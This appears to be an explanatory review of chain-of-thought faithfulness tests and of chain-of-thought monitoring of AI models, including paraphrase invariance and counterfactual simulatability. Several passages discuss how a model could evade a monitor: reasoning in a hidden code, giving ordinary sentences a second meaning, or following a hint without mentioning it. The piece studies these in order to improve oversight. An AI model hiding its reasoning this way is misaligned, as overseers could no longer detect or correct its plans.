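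If a chain of thought leads another model to the same answer, it is not the emptiest kind of stock text. "Apples are a fruit, so the answer is 9" would not lead another model to 9 if its conclusion were removed. But a detailed rationalization could pass this test, because a text can lead a reader to an answer even if the original model reached it another way. Participants in a small user study also tended to prefer the chains that produced more agreement, so transfer may reflect how plausible a chain is more than how faithful it is to the model's reasoning.

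### Explaining a model and monitoring it

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation of the model's computation. They count a chain as faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the conclusion, and disclose all the relevant causes. By this definition, the chain 23 + 20 + 6 = 49 is unfaithful even if the model added every number, because the method is wrong. To meet their completeness requirement, a chain needs only enough detail for someone to understand or predict the model's behaviour, not a record of every internal operation.

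"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way of interpreting the model. The share was higher in some areas where mistakes are dangerous, with 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. The paper supports keeping chains of thought as a useful means of communication, but recommends checking them against the model's internal workings.

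In one test of whether a reasoning step matters, a statement counts as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. But Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer after a wrong number was inserted because it corrected the number, and it would be odd to call that step irrelevant. The test works only if the experimenter also reads the reasoning that follows the altered step.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that a monitor reading a model's chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, but consider it useful alongside other safeguards. The two positions are compatible, because an incomplete account of a calculation can still reveal that a model is planning to cheat. Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers.

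*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. A standard language model can perform only a limited number of successive operations before it has to write a token, so a complicated plan that needs more of them must pass through the text. This doesn't apply to short calculations such as the apple question, which a model can do without writing anything down. It also wouldn't hold for models that pass long sequences of internal states from one step to the next without turning them into words.

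*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* is more pessimistic about monitoring. It argues that the written reasoning is uninformative on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The second point is more about how fast the monitor can act than how informative the text is. If a model follows its written steps on hard tasks, those steps are informative there, which fits Sheffield and colleagues' argument.

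A monitor also needs the chain to mention a hint whenever the model follows it, but the rest of the chain can vary. Suppose a model follows the teacher's hint and says so at the beginning of one chain and at the end of another, with different arithmetic in each. The chains would score poorly for explanation consistency, but a monitor would catch the hint both times. If the model instead always wrote the same calculation and never mentioned the hint, its chains would score perfectly and the monitor would miss the hint's influence.

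### Rewording the chain and predicting new answers

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a test they call paraphrase invariance, which rewords the chain of thought rather than the prompt. A second model paraphrases the reasoning after every step or every few steps, and the original model continues from the new version. If the original model's behaviour and performance stay much the same, it probably doesn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording. A strong version of the test would also replace anything without a clear meaning, such as a 20-digit number that doesn't come from the question.

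The rewording has to be frequent because a model could reason in a hidden code for many steps and then state the result in plain English, which would survive a single paraphrase at the end. Even frequent rewording could fail, since a model could in principle give ordinary sentences a second meaning.

Failing the test also doesn't prove that a model uses a hidden code. Von Recum and colleagues' models did worse after rewording, apparently partly because the new text contained fewer expressions of doubt. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure paraphrase invariance but don't require it in their main proposal. Nobody can check it before a model is trained, and Sheffield and colleagues suspect that current models would fail a strict version of the test.

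Counterfactual simulatability tests whether a reader can use a model's explanation for one question to predict its answers to related ones. For example, the explanation "23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9" implies that the model would answer 7 if the cafeteria in the problem bought 4 apples instead of 6. If the model has memorized the 9 and gives it again, the explanation fails the test.

This test doesn't penalize a model for having two valid methods, as a comparison of two chains would. Whether the explanation subtracts first or adds first, a reader would predict 7. The test can also expose a hint that the explanation doesn't mention. If the model misreads 20 as 2 in its explanation, a reader would predict 27 even without the teacher's remark, and would be wrong if the model returned to 9 when the remark was removed.

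The test needs a baseline, because a reader who can do arithmetic would predict 7 without seeing any explanation. If readers predict 80% of a model's answers from the questions alone and 85% with the explanations, the explanations add only five percentage points. Questions on which the model makes unusual mistakes are more useful, since a reader can't predict those answers just by solving the problem.

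An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers even if the model didn't use the method it describes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds would probably predict its answers to most sums, because any correct method of adding gives the same totals as the one the model actually used.
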